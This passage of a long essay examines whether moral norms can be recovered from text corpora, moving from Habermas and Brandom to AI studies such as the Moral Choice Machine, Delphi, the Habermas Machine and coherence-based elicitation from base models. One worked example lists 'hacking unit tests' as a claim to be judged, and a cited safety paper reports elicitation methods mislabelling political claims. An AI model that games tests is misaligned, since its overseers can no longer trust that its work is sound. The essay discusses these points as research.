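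Habermas's argument also risks circularity, which Brandom's reply to him mentions as a common fault of such appeals to self-contradiction. A philosopher who counts only fair discussion as "arguing" will find that everyone who argues has accepted fairness. The parish example suggests that Habermas's case isn't merely verbal, because people who have never heard of his theory do stop trusting a discussion when they learn that someone was kept out. That is good evidence for norms of discussion, but not yet for any others.

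### From fair discussion to moral rules

Habermas tried to supply the rest with two principles. The discourse principle, (D), appears in Habermas (1998) as a condition on all norms of action. The universalization principle, (U), covers only moral norms, meaning those that bind everyone unconditionally. In slightly simplified form:

- (D) A norm is valid only if everyone it affects could agree to it as a participant in a practical discourse, that is, a discourse about what people should do.
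- (U) A moral norm is valid just in case everyone concerned could accept, jointly and without coercion, what its general observance would foreseeably mean for each person's interests and values.

Under a rule in an old household manual, a husband could open his wife's letters but she could not open his. To apply (U), one asks what would follow if every couple obeyed this rule. Only the wives would lose their privacy. They could hardly accept that without some pressure, so the rule fails, however many households once followed it. The rule "You shouldn't read other people's letters" does better, but people would still have to discuss what it requires of an executor sorting a dead man's papers. Habermas, following the legal theorist Klaus Günther, treated that discussion as a separate discourse about application.

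Habermas at first claimed that one could formally deduce (U) from (D) and the presuppositions of argument. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that he soon weakened this, and later said that one arrives at (U) "abductively", as the best available hypothesis about what makes moral norms binding. According to the earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, a successful deduction would probably need three premises. It would go something like this:

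1. By (D), a norm is valid only if everyone affected could agree to it in a discourse.
2. A moral norm binds people in general, so accepting it affects how each of them can pursue their interests and their idea of a good life.
3. Participants in a discourse presuppose that everyone can be heard and that nobody agrees under pressure.
4. So a moral norm is valid only if everyone could freely accept its effects on each person.

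This argument is reasonable, but it relies mostly on (D). The presuppositions are rules for conducting a discussion, and they don't imply that a norm's validity depends on whether everyone could agree to it. Someone who believes that moral norms are God's commands, or that the right norms are whichever produce the most happiness, can listen to everyone, speak honestly and threaten nobody, and still reject (D). The argument also establishes only half of (U), because it shows that valid moral norms pass the test but not that every norm that passes is valid. Arguing therefore doesn't by itself commit a speaker to (U), and some philosophers who otherwise share Habermas's approach do without it.

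Habermas made (U) even more demanding by holding that a moral judgment is fully reasonable only if it comes out of an actual discussion with everyone affected and wins their agreement. Kant thought that one conscientious person could work out what duty requires, and a modern philosopher might treat (U) as a thought experiment about what people would accept. Such a discussion is often impossible, for example when the question is what to do about a patient in a coma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that for many moral rules, perhaps most, people can have only partial justifications, meaning arguments that don't convince everyone but that nobody has conclusively defeated.

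### What a corpus can contribute to the test

Habermas distinguished a norm's social acceptance (it is in force among some group) from its validity (it deserves their assent). *Diskursmoral*, a Danish essay on his moral theory, quotes him as saying that people who have come to see their traditions as mere convention must constantly distinguish the norms that others in fact recognise from those that are worthy of recognition.

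A corpus records social acceptance fairly directly. A hundred letters in which wives apologise for opening their husbands' post would be good evidence that the manual's rule was in force in those homes, but they wouldn't make the rule any more valid. If one wife wrote to a newspaper to ask why her husband's letters should be private when hers weren't, her letter would be weak evidence of what most people accepted. It would still bear on the rule's validity because it gives a reason against the rule, and that reason would be no stronger if the newspaper printed it a thousand times.

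Habermas thought that discourse tests moral norms whose content comes from everyday life, rather than producing norms from nothing. Old text may therefore be useful to it. He used the term "lifeworld" for the practices, roles and norms that people grow up with and mostly take for granted. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, people normally assume that these norms rest on good reasons. They start to discuss a norm when someone breaks or rejects it, or when a new situation makes it unclear what the norm requires.

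A corpus could therefore supply an enormous number of candidates for testing. The selection would be skewed, because people write more about norms that cause trouble. The norm about calling appears in Nora and Sam's exchange about the ladder only because Sam didn't call. If he had phoned on Friday, the norm would still have applied, but there might have been no trace of it.

It is harder to say whether a finished record can also do some of the testing, but it can certainly help to eliminate norms. (D) works mainly by identifying invalid norms, and the wife's letter may contain an objection to the manual's rule that nobody managed to answer. People probably examined slavery more thoroughly in decades of debate than they could have in any single meeting. Habermas's theory leaves people with partial justifications most of the time anyway, so it would be odd to dismiss the arguments in a corpus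 for being incomplete.

Readers can learn a lot from the arguments recorded in a corpus, but they can't put a new objection to the author of the manual or ask the wives who apologised whether they meant it. The people whom the original debate left out can't join in now, either. A language model could generate the missing objections and replies, and some might be excellent, but this would still be a thought experiment in which nobody affected had agreed to anything.

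Habermas also held that a social scientist can understand other people's reasons only by judging whether they are good ones. Thomas McCarthy and others replied that interpreters need their own sense of what a good reason is, but don't have to take sides. McCarthy's position seems more plausible, since historians explain the case for trial by ordeal without deciding each time whether to endorse it. On either view, a program that only counted arguments for and against a rule would leave out the part of the work that bears on validity.

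### Are moral norms a kind of fact?

In 2000 the *European Journal of Philosophy* published Habermas's long essay on Brandom's *Making It Explicit* together with Brandom's reply. Habermas (2000) called the book a milestone in theoretical philosophy, but objected that it assimilates norms to facts. He thought this caused problems for his understanding of morality as obligations that people have to justify to each other.

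The objection starts from two roles that agreement can play. If chemists agree about the boiling point of a liquid, their agreement is evidence that they have discovered an existing fact. But when neighbours agree to take turns clearing snow, their cooperation consists in the agreement itself, since there was no rota to discover. Habermas worried that if norms were facts, people would only have to discover them and would have nothing to decide.

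Brandom accepts the distinction but thinks his theory preserves it. He uses "fact" for anything a true claim states, so some facts are normative and others are not. If the universe has enough mass to collapse one day, that is a fact regardless of what anyone does. Facts about commitments and entitlements depend instead on how people treat each other, and people can create new ones, for instance by making a promise.

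Habermas and Brandom disagree in this way about why bank employees ought to wear ties. Habermas says the justification rests less on facts than on values, such as the connection people in a bourgeois culture see between formal dress and trustworthiness with money. Brandom replies that these values are commitments of the employees or their customers, and if people do have these commitments, it is a fact that they have them.

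This answers the charge that Brandom treats norms as already there to be discovered. It doesn't show which commitments people ought to have, and Brandom doesn't claim it does. He points out that the words "morality" and "ethics" never occur in his book. He leaves open whether moral reasons are a distinct kind of reason, and whether one could follow Habermas in looking for moral commitments implicit in all discourse. On Brandom's view, a corpus might well provide evidence of normative facts, such as that bank customers in 1960 expected ties, but it wouldn't answer Habermas's question about which norms deserve assent.

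Habermas and Brandom also disagree about what language is for. Habermas held that speech inherently aims at reaching understanding, and complained that Brandom's scorekeeper is more like an observer than someone the speaker expects to answer. Brandom concedes that this is largely fair, but denies that language as a whole has any aim. He compares people in conversation to ballroom dancers, who share a dance by making different movements. If he is right, one can't derive norms of argument from the purpose of speech, though people may still have good reasons to adopt them when they want to settle something together.

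Testa (2009), in *Criticism and normativity*, describes the underlying question as whether a language game presupposes its norms or institutes them as it is played. Habermas thought speakers need some formal rules of rationality before they can institute any norms, while Brandom thinks the practice itself is enough. The four presuppositions don't settle the question, since people could have acquired them through centuries of argument.

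### Taking norms for AI from communication

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2022), in *In conversation with Artificial Intelligence*, ask what makes a conversation go well and use the answer to propose norms for chatbots. They begin with types of utterance. "It's raining" is correct if it is raining, but advice is good only if it serves a goal the listener has reason to pursue. They are wary of chatbots saying "I'm so angry", which seems to presuppose a mind, and of chatbots making promises they can't remember or keep. The worry about promises applies less to an agent that can store notes and carry out tasks.

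The norms also depend on what a conversation is for. Scientific discussion aims at knowledge, so a chatbot should respect evidence, distinguish fact from opinion, and be able to state the value judgments behind a conclusion. For public political discussion, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat civility as central because it allows people who disagree to cooperate. They cite Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew within twenty-four hours of its release in 2016 because it was posting obscene and inflammatory messages. They also list Habermas's four presuppositions in a footnote and think designers could approximate them.

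Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's discussion of civility relies on something very like the distinction between social acceptance and validity. They recommend only those conventions of civility that express respect, tolerance and consideration, because hierarchical and racist societies have demanded elaborate shows of deference and called them good manners. A chatbot trained on a corpus would need a similar standard to choose among the conventions it found there, and the conventions themselves don't provide one.

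*A Habermasian Framework for AI Superalignment*, a post by Myers on the forum LessWrong, draws much more directly on Habermas. Myers proposes that an AI system should be able to justify its decisions to everyone affected, under idealised conditions of dialogue. Developers would train it on rules of procedure rather than a list of values. Several sub-agents with different perspectives would debate each decision within the system, and auditors would measure how many perspectives the system had considered. Myers leaves open how many sub-agents this would take and how to stop them from settling into an empty consensus. One commenter found the proposal too abstract to solve the main problems of alignment.

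The sub-agents are the weak point by Habermas's own standard. They might be a good way to find objections, but a simulated tenant can't consent on behalf of a real one. Myers has also attributed to Habermas the view that all human values derive from the ideal speech situation, which goes well beyond anything Habermas held. Habermas thought that the content of norms comes from the lifeworld, and that many values belong to particular people or communities. For example, whether Tom should become a doctor depends on his talents, his history and what he wants from life. A fair discussion may help him decide, but he has to bring those things to it.

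The Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *Science* in 2024, involved real people directly. Small groups in Britain considered divisive issues such as immigration and the minimum wage, and each participant wrote down an opinion. A language model drafted statements that the whole group might endorse, a second model predicted how each participant would rank them, and the system chose a statement with broad predicted support. The participants then criticised the statement, and the system revised it. They preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards.

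The model had still learned to write from a corpus, and its training presumably influenced which compromises it generated. But the opinions it had to reconcile came from the participants, who could object to the result. The procedure fell short of Habermas's idea of discourse in other ways. Participants gave their reasons to the model rather than to each other, and the few people discussing immigration didn't include most of those an immigration policy would affect. A statement they all endorsed was therefore good evidence of what that group could accept, but much weaker evidence that the policy was justified.

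## Can moral verdicts be read out of a corpus?

A verdict is a judgment that some act is wrong, permissible or required. Verdicts are the easiest part of the recovery claim to test, because researchers can give a system a list of acts and count how often its verdicts match people's. They have done this since 2019, at first by measuring the distance between sentence embeddings and more recently by having base models label the acts. There is now good evidence that models learn from text which everyday acts people condemn. The evidence is much weaker for acts that people disagree about, and for the claim that researchers have located norms inside the models.

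### Measuring the distance to "yes" and "no"

The early methods use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words or sentences. Programs learn these lists from text, so that sentences with related meanings get similar lists. If we treat each list as an arrow, the cosine of the angle between two arrows measures how similar the sentences are. The cosine is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

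In 2019, Jentzsch, Schramowski and colleagues, in *The Moral Choice Machine*, used embeddings to score actions. They embedded a question such as "Should I murder people?" along with a positive and a negative answer, and computed

bias(q, a, b) = cos(a, q) − cos(b, q),

where q is the question, a is "Yes, I should" and b is "No, I should not". A negative score means that the question lies nearer to "no". They averaged the score over ten questions, including "Is it okay to …?" and "Is it polite to …?". "Murder" got −0.515 and "smile" got 0.348.

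They ran this on a hundred verbs: the fifty most closely associated with pleasant words and the fifty most closely associated with unpleasant ones, according to a separate set of word embeddings trained on Google News. The pleasant verbs averaged −0.007 on the new score and the unpleasant ones −0.369. The correlation between a verb's score and its pleasantness was 0.73.

Jentzsch and colleagues concluded that text contains "recoverable and accurate imprints" of people's moral choices. But they correlated the score with pleasantness, not with people's moral judgments, and choosing verbs from the two extremes made a high correlation easier to get. The pleasant list includes "brunch", "picnic" and "sightsee", and the unpleasant list includes "rot", "suppurate" and "miscount". "Slander" scored worse than "murder", and "negative" had the worst score, −0.763. The same procedure also linked nurses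 with "she" and presidents with "he", because it measures which answer tends to occur with a subject, whether the association comes from a norm or a prejudice.

Another difficulty was that the line between the two groups of verbs fell at about −0.2 rather than 0. Someone who took the sign of the score as the verdict would have concluded that the average pleasant verb was very slightly forbidden. Putting the line in the right place required already knowing which verbs belonged on which side.

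Patrick Schramowski and colleagues developed the idea in a 2022 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. They used a version of BERT, a Google model trained by filling in missing words, that other researchers had tuned to compare sentences. They embedded questions about various actions and used principal component analysis to find the line along which the embeddings varied most. Bad actions mostly fell towards one end and good actions towards the other, so they called this line the moral direction and scored new phrases by their position on it. The method doesn't need "yes" and "no" answers, but principal component analysis doesn't identify which end is good. The researchers had to decide that from their own knowledge that murder is bad and smiling isn't.

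### Verdicts that people supplied

Liwei Jiang and colleagues, mostly at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, assembled about 1.7 million moral judgments from crowd workers into a dataset called the Commonsense Norm Bank. They trained a language model directly on these judgments to make Delphi, which they released in 2021. Delphi judged 92.8 percent of test cases correctly, compared with 60.2 percent for GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model that hadn't been trained on the dataset.

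"Correctly" here means as the crowd workers did. The test cases came from the same collection as the training cases, so the score shows that a model can learn to predict crowd workers' judgments from a very large number of other such judgments. It doesn't show that anyone could have got those verdicts from ordinary writing. Delphi's pretraining presumably helped, but one can't tell from the 92.8 percent how much. GPT-3's lower score doesn't show that ordinary writing is insufficient, since a model can answer poorly in an unfamiliar format even if it has learned what it needs. Zeerak Talat and colleagues criticised the project for treating averaged opinions as ethical judgments, an objection that concerns the authority claim.

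Olson and Forbus also taught their program norms, but with plain sentences instead of labelled cases. In the program, "should" marks an act as obligatory, "can" or "may" marks it as optional, and "do not" marks it as impermissible. The program treats each sentence as evidence, assigning 0.9 of the weight to the status the speaker stated and leaving 0.1 uncommitted because no speaker is completely reliable. It then combines the evidence using Dempster's rule, from the mathematical theory of evidence.

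In one example, a bus driver tells the program that it may eat on the bus. Two friends tell it not to, a stranger tells it that it should, and a sign reads "You can eat on the bus." The program ends up with a belief of about 0.47 that eating on the bus is optional, 0.47 that it is impermissible, and 0.04 that it is obligatory. It gives every source the same weight, although the driver and the sign presumably have more authority over the bus than the friends.

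Olson and Forbus tested the system on 100 sentences that introduce norms or report how common something is, and 135 that do neither, such as "Karli yelled in the library". It recognised all 100 and mistook 4 of the others for sentences of this kind. Afterwards it answered all 94 questions about what it had learned, half on what is permissible and half on what is common. For example, it had learned both that one shouldn't steal and that people sometimes do.

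The Moral Choice Machine can't distinguish what people should do from what they often do. Olson and Forbus's program can, because its designers wrote rules for words like "should" and "often" and the sentences were simple enough for the rules to work. None of those rules would turn Nora's "You could have called" into a norm about warning the lender, and most norms in a corpus are implied in the same way.

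### Labels that predict one another

Base models allow a better test of what text alone can teach, since nobody has given them moral labels in post-training. But a base model only continues text, so it may answer a direct question badly even if it has learned a lot about the subject. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner et al., 2025) describes Internal Coherence Maximization, an algorithm for getting around this. It takes a set of unlabeled claims and searches for the true-or-false labels that fit together best according to the model.

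The algorithm gives each complete set of labels D a score:

U(D) = α · Σ log P(label i | claim i, all the other claims with their labels) − I(D).

The sum measures mutual predictability. For each claim, it adds the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the claim's label when shown all the other labelled claims but not that label. The sum is high if the labels follow a pattern that the model can pick up from examples. The constant α sets how much the sum counts.

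I(D) measures logical inconsistency by counting contradictions among the labels, such as labelling both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" as true. Without this term, the algorithm could score well by labelling every claim true, since a label is easy to predict when all the others are the same.

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
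2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests, the small programs that check whether code works, is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

There are sixteen ways to label them, but only four avoid contradiction:

| Claim 1 | Claim 2 | Claim 3 | Claim 4 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | True | False | True | Honesty and correct code are the harmless options |
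| True | False | True | False | Lying and hacking the tests are the harmless options |
| False | True | True | False | Honesty is harmless, but so is hacking the tests |
| True | False | False | True | Lying is harmless, but so is correct code |

A model that has learned to group lying with cheating will predict the labels in the bottom two rows poorly from one another. The top two rows are both consistent with that grouping, but the model ranks the first higher because of what it has learned about the word "harmless".

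One can check every labelling of four claims by hand, but a thousand claims have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible labellings, so the algorithm searches for a high-scoring one instead of trying them all. It starts by labelling a few claims at random, usually eight. At each step it picks a claim, gives it the label the model rates most probable given the other labels, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the total score goes up. Early in the search it sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, which helps it recover from a bad start.

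*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) applied this algorithm to moral cases, using four base models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters: Mistral-7B, OLMo2-13B and two from Meta's Llama-3.1 family. The models labelled 2,024 items from the Norm Bank, such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice", and 4,096 from ETHICS, a benchmark of short scenarios sorted by type of moral reasoning.

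All four models reached at least 81 percent accuracy on the Norm Bank. When the researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B directly for its verdicts, it did barely better than chance. The labels were also more accurate than the answers of the post-trained chat versions of the same models. In a larger experiment, Alizadeh and colleagues trained a separate model on labels produced this way. It got between 71 and 75 percent of new Norm Bank items right, close to the score of a model trained on human labels.

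The ETHICS results varied by type of item. Commonsense morality items describe an act, such as "I fed my neighbor's dog the expired meat", and the model judges whether the act was clearly wrong. On these items, Llama-3.1-8B scored 65 percent when asked directly and 86 percent with the algorithm, and Mistral-7B went from 67 to 96 percent. On both the duty items and the justice items, Llama-3.1-8B improved from about 58 to 80 percent.

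The gains on utilitarian items were much smaller. Llama-3.1-8B went from 52 to 60 percent, Mistral-7B from 49 to 60, and the largest Llama from 76 to 82. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of weighing consequences for different people, but their sample item suggests a simpler explanation. It describes two afternoons of hide-and-seek with a little brother. In one he giggled whenever he was caught, and in the other he got tired enough to nap without whining. The prompt opens with a question about which statement is more useful, followed by an instruction to judge which is more pleasant. Neither question is about what anyone ought to do, and a parent could reasonably prefer the nap. Scores on such items, high or low, are therefore weak evidence of whether models have learned utilitarian ethics.

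Alizadeh and colleagues also used 8,094 statements that Jiang's team had made by combining 38 human rights with 213 groups of people. Base models gave the wrong answer about 12 percent of the time and chat models about 10 percent, but the algorithm's labels were wrong only 4.1 percent of the time. The researchers treat the errors as social bias, but half of the statements are worded as fact. One is that people from North Korea have the right to leave any country, including their own. A model that labels this false is marked down for bias, although it may be right about North Korean law. All the models made fewer errors when the wording was "should have the right", so some of the supposed bias may be correct information about how badly governments treat people.

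### Whether the models had seen the answers

The benchmarks had been online for some years when developers trained these four models, so the training data may have included test items and their answers. The Norm Bank and ETHICS also aren't fully independent of each other, because Jiang and colleagues built part of the Norm Bank from ETHICS.

Wen and colleagues considered this problem for their own benchmarks, which cover mathematics, common misconceptions and helpfulness. They argue that it isn't too serious, partly because Llama base models did little better than chance when asked directly, and partly because the team had changed the format of the questions. The first point doesn't help much, because their algorithm was designed for models that can fail to show what they have learned when asked directly, and such models could equally fail to show memorised answers.

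OLMo2 would allow a better check, because its developers published its training data, but Alizadeh and colleagues don't report searching that data for their test items. OLMo2's midtraining also included instruction data, so even the "base" model hadn't learned only from ordinary prose.

Some overlap would be compatible with recovery. The longer commonsense cases in ETHICS come from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. A model trained on one of these threads could have learned the verdict from the replies, which is a legitimate way to learn from text. But it might have learned only the verdict on that quarrel. To show that a model has recovered a norm, researchers need to test it on quarrels that nobody has written about before.

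The benchmark's choice of cases also matters. The ETHICS team discarded ambiguous items and kept those on which annotators strongly agreed, in some cases four out of five. An accuracy of 86 percent therefore means that the model agreed with a clear majority on 86 percent of these easy cases. If the question is whether text reveals the norms in force among some group, the group's own opinion is the right comparison. Habermas would call such agreement evidence of social acceptance, but it can't be evidence of validity, since a model with better moral judgment than the annotators would get a lower score for it.

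### How "wrong" gets its meaning

In the table of four labellings, the top two rows sort the acts into the same two groups but give them opposite verdicts, so the pattern alone gives no reason to prefer the top row. A method that relied only on the pattern could find the right groups and still get every verdict backwards.

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested several techniques for finding a direction in a model's internal activity that separates true claims from false ones. The unsupervised techniques find a direction but don't determine which end is "true", and some methods rely on human labels to settle this. Following earlier work, the researchers chose whichever end scored better, which they could do only because they had the correct answers.

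Internal Coherence Maximization uses the wording of the prompt to settle which way round the labels go. The claim about the neighbour's dog includes the words "clearly wrong", and the model has learned from its corpus how people use them. This seems to work well. In one experiment, on common misconceptions, Wen and colleagues made all the initial labels wrong, and the final accuracy fell only moderately. What the model had learned about the words was enough to turn the labels the right way round.

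Using the word "wrong" in the prompt doesn't undermine the result, because anyone who wants to know what a reader has learned from an advice column also has to ask in words she understands. But it does mean that the result is about which acts the writers in a corpus tend to call wrong. Wen and colleagues tested a prompt whose words didn't pick out the intended standard. They defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, but told the model only to judge which poem was better. The algorithm did no better than guessing, because it can only bring out concepts that are already prominent in the model.

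The reverse also happens, when a concept nobody asked about is too prominent. Canavan and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B political statements and asked which were factually correct. Nearly every technique produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their truth, including a less computationally demanding substitute for Wen and colleagues' algorithm. The substitute did better on another dataset, where it was the only technique that didn't tend to label comments by whether they were toxic when the question was whether they were sexually explicit. The algorithm that Alizadeh and colleagues used may therefore be less prone to such mistakes than other methods, but it probably isn't immune. On moral cases, it might label acts by how unpleasant they sound, as the Moral Choice Machine seems to have done.

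Disputed norms are harder still. Canavan and colleagues mixed solutions to arithmetic problems with typically liberal or conservative claims about what ought to happen. They wanted confident labels for the arithmetic and scores in the middle for the politics. They measured the share of the total spread in the scores that came from the arithmetic, where 50 percent would mean equal confidence in both. None of the methods that worked without the correct answers reached 60 percent. This is worrying even if political questions have right answers, because the corpus is full of people disagreeing about them, and a model that learned well from it would have learned about the disagreement too.

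*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation of such methods. It defines coherence as the joint likelihood of a model's behaviours, and shows that maximising it favours answers that are simple to describe given the pretrained model's existing predictions. If this is right, the algorithm would not tend to correct a prejudice that runs consistently through a corpus. Suppose a developer trained a model only on old household manuals, then used the algorithm to label claims about who may open whose letters. The privilege of husbands to open their wives' letters would be highly coherent, and the algorithm would recover it.

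### Five directions inside the models

Labels don't show how a model arrives at its verdicts. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, looked for moral concepts in the activations of fourteen models, seven of them base models. Activations are the numbers a model computes at each layer while it processes text. The search was based on Moral Foundations Theory, which divides people's moral concerns into Care, Fairness, Loyalty, Authority and Sanctity.

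The researchers began with about 200 one-sentence scenes for each foundation. In a typical Care scene, a girl smirks at a stranger who has dropped a phone. The control scenes show people breaking mere conventions. For each layer, the researchers averaged the activations for the Care scenes, subtracted the average for the control scenes, and called the result the Care direction. They then took Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation and measured how far each post's activations pointed in the corresponding direction.

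In all seven base models, posts about a foundation tended to score higher than the control texts. Yu and colleagues measured the gap with a standardised Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance the scores in one group would have to move to match those in the other, divided by the typical spread within a group. The gap ranged from 0.16 to 0.71.

These are small gaps. If both sets of scores followed bell curves of equal width, the curves would overlap by about 72 percent at a distance of 0.71 and about 94 percent at 0.16. Yu and colleagues also report the chance that a random post about the foundation scores higher than a random control text, which would be 50 percent for a useless direction. The median across the base models ranged from 56.2 percent for Loyalty, the hardest foundation to separate, to 61.1 percent for Authority, the easiest. The directions carry some information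 about the posts, but not enough to sort individual posts reliably.

Even these figures are somewhat inflated, because they come from whichever of the dozens of layers tested separated the texts best. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, the order was reversed in a third of the layers, with the control texts scoring higher. Post-training reduced this share to 4 percent. The directions also don't fit the theory very well. The theory groups Care with Fairness, but in twelve of the fourteen models Fairness lay closer to Authority than to Care.

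In their other main experiment, which is more impressive, Yu and colleagues changed a model's activations while it answered a questionnaire about moral concerns. They added or subtracted some of the Care direction, and did the same for the other foundations. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the answers about that foundation shifted steadily in the expected direction. The interventions hardly affected the models' general abilities, lowering scores on a broad knowledge test by at most 2.25 percentage points in the eleven models the researchers checked. The directions therefore influence the judgments a model gives, as well as correlating with moral language.

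### A norm or only a topic

A direction can affect a model's answers without containing a norm. The Care direction distinguishes scenes of cruelty from breaches of convention, but not the view that cruelty is wrong from the view that it is fine, because the scenes used to construct it never varied in that respect. Two Reddit posts about mocking a stranger, one outraged and the other amused, might both score high on it.

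When Yu and colleagues broke the directions down into smaller components, many looked like topics. They used a technique that finds recurring features in a model's activations, and collected the web pages that activated each feature most strongly. One Care feature responded to pages about disease prevention, including advice on preventing cavities in children. An Authority feature responded to job titles containing the word "assistant". A Fairness feature concerned the quality of evidence in medical studies. People have norms about all of these topics, but a model needs to represent dentistry whether or not it has learned that parents ought to take their children to the dentist.

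The steering experiment doesn't rule out this reading. Making a subject more prominent could lead a model to rate it as more important on a questionnaire. Schramowski's moral direction, by contrast, does run from bad to good, but it may not distinguish morally bad from merely nasty.

Testing whether a model has learned a norm or only a topic requires keeping the topic fixed and changing the verdict. In one of the ETHICS items about justice, a cleaner claims to deserve a new car from her boss for keeping the boss's house clean, which the model should label unreasonable. Replacing the car with ordinary wages makes the claim reasonable but leaves the topic the same. The ETHICS team added altered versions of scenarios for this purpose, and filtered out items that a program could solve from superficial cues. A model that only recognised topics would do badly on them. Alizadeh and colleagues report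 accuracy on justice of 80 percent for the small Llama and 94 percent for the large one. These results are therefore better evidence of norms than any of the directions.

### How much of recovery this establishes

The recovery claim has good support for verdicts on short, everyday cases where most annotators agree. Base models sort such cases much as people do without being given moral labels, and some of the cases can't be sorted by topic. The tests may overlap with the training data, which makes the exact percentages doubtful, but memorised items are unlikely to explain gains of this size in four models from three developers. Newer models probably recover more, since these models date from 2024 and are small by current standards, and the larger Llama model scored about 12 points higher on ETHICS than the smaller one.

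The support doesn't extend to contested norms, where the available methods tend to give confident verdicts on questions the corpus leaves open. It doesn't extend to a particular writer's norms either. From these experiments, we can learn only what most crowd workers think about reading other people's letters, not what the advice columnist thought. The benchmarks also contain few cases in which a norm everyone accepts conflicts with a duty everyone accepts, as when the executor has to sort a dead man's papers.

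A more convincing test would use cases that people wrote after the models' training data ended. The cases would come in pairs that share a topic but differ in verdict, and the test would give credit for recognising that people disagree. A model could pass and still be unable to explain what the executor may read and why. Verdicts alone would also prepare it poorly for new kinds of cases, such as e-mail. The columnist's reason, that whoever writes a letter chooses who reads it, applies to e-mail even if no one has listed a verdict for it.

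## Can reasons and commitments be recovered as well as verdicts?

Two readers of the advice column might agree that you shouldn't read other people's letters but disagree about why. One thinks the writer of a letter should get to choose who reads it. The other thinks snooping destroys trust when it is discovered. They will give the same verdict on almost every ordinary case, but if nobody could ever find out that someone had read a letter, only the first reader would still have a reason to object. A benchmark of ordinary cases therefore couldn't show which reason a model had learned.

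### What a reason involves

A learner that has recovered the columnist's reason can identify which facts count for or against opening a letter, and can exclude irrelevant ones such as the colour of the envelope. It can also identify what would defeat the reason and what the columnist would have to take back after a good objection.

*Limitations of Skeptical Default Reasoning* (2013) summarises the American philosopher John Pollock's distinction between two ways of defeating a reason. A rebutting defeater is a reason to deny the conclusion, while an undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the original reason supports it. *Defeasible Reasoning in OSCAR*, which describes a reasoning program, gives an example of undercutting in which Fred looks blue to someone wearing blue-tinted glasses. His looking blue no longer supports the conclusion that he is blue, though the glasses don't show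 that he isn't.

Suppose your flatmate has gone missing, and a letter on her desk may reveal where she went. The writer chose her as his reader, which is a reason for you not to read it. Her safety rebuts that reason by outweighing it, but the reason still counts, so you should read no more than you need to, and you may owe both of them an explanation. Now suppose the writer has posted the letter online. This undercuts the reason, because he has chosen everyone as his readers, and you owe nobody an explanation. You may read the letter in both cases, but someone who knew only that verdict wouldn't know how much to read or whether they owed anyone an explanation.

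Withdrawing a commitment also requires some precision about which one to give up. If the columnist concedes that an executor has to open a dead man's letters, she must give up the rule "never read other people's letters". She can keep her reason for the rule, but she now needs to say something about the people who wrote to him.

### Keeping score of an absent author

Writing preserves many reasons and commitments as well as verdicts. Newspapers print objections to columns and sometimes the columnist's reply, journals publish retractions, and judges explain why the losing side's arguments failed.

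But Nora and Sam's exchange about the ladder doesn't show whether she ever lent him anything again, what tone she used, or whether the neighbours started to avoid him. People also withdraw many claims by no longer making them. A columnist who never answers an objection may have conceded it privately or never seen it.

In *Deontic Scorekeeping, Commitment Laundering, and the Ring of Gyges*, an essay on Brandom and language models, Milco describes reading an absent author as a modified form of scorekeeping. A reader of Plato can't challenge him and knows that Plato never had this reader in mind. The reader still assumes that Plato gave reasons much as people do now, and adjusts the interpretation until Plato's statements fit together as well as possible.

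The same method works for the columnist. If she condemns snooping in March and in June tells a mother to read her son's diary, she may allow an exception for parents, or she may have changed her mind. Her other columns could show which is true. But the method needs enough text by one author, and a corpus also contains many short comments by people whose other writing nobody could identify.

### Three letters about a ladder

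Commitments belong to particular speakers, and a corpus mixes the writing of millions. Adding up what they say can produce a position that none of them could hold. Suppose three people write to the local paper about Sam, who told Nora he would return her ladder by Friday and didn't. They agree that he did wrong if and only if what he said was a promise and such promises are binding.

| Writer | "It was a promise" | "Such promises bind" | "So he did wrong" |
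|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Cora | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Ben thinks that casual promises between neighbours don't bind anyone. Cora thinks Sam was only saying what he expected to do. Each of the three holds consistent views, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that no procedure, whether majority voting or another, can treat all people alike and all propositions alike and still turn every combination of consistent individual views into a complete and consistent collective one.

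One could restore consistency by denying that it was a promise, by denying that such promises bind, or by condemning Sam. Each option overrules two of the three writers. An algorithm that penalises contradictions, such as Internal Coherence Maximization, would have to choose one, and it couldn't do so by counting the letters.

Designers of dialogue games, which are formal rules for conducting an argument, avoid the problem by keeping a separate public list of commitments for each participant. *An Explanation-oriented Inquiry Dialogue Game for Expert Collaborative Recommendations* (2025) adds a list of everything the participants have agreed on. For the three letters, combining the individual lists would produce many contradictions. The list of agreements would contain only the conditional about when Sam did wrong, which doesn't settle whether he did. Milco objects to pooling on a larger scale,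 arguing that anyone who tried to hold the sum of human knowledge as their own view would be incoherent.

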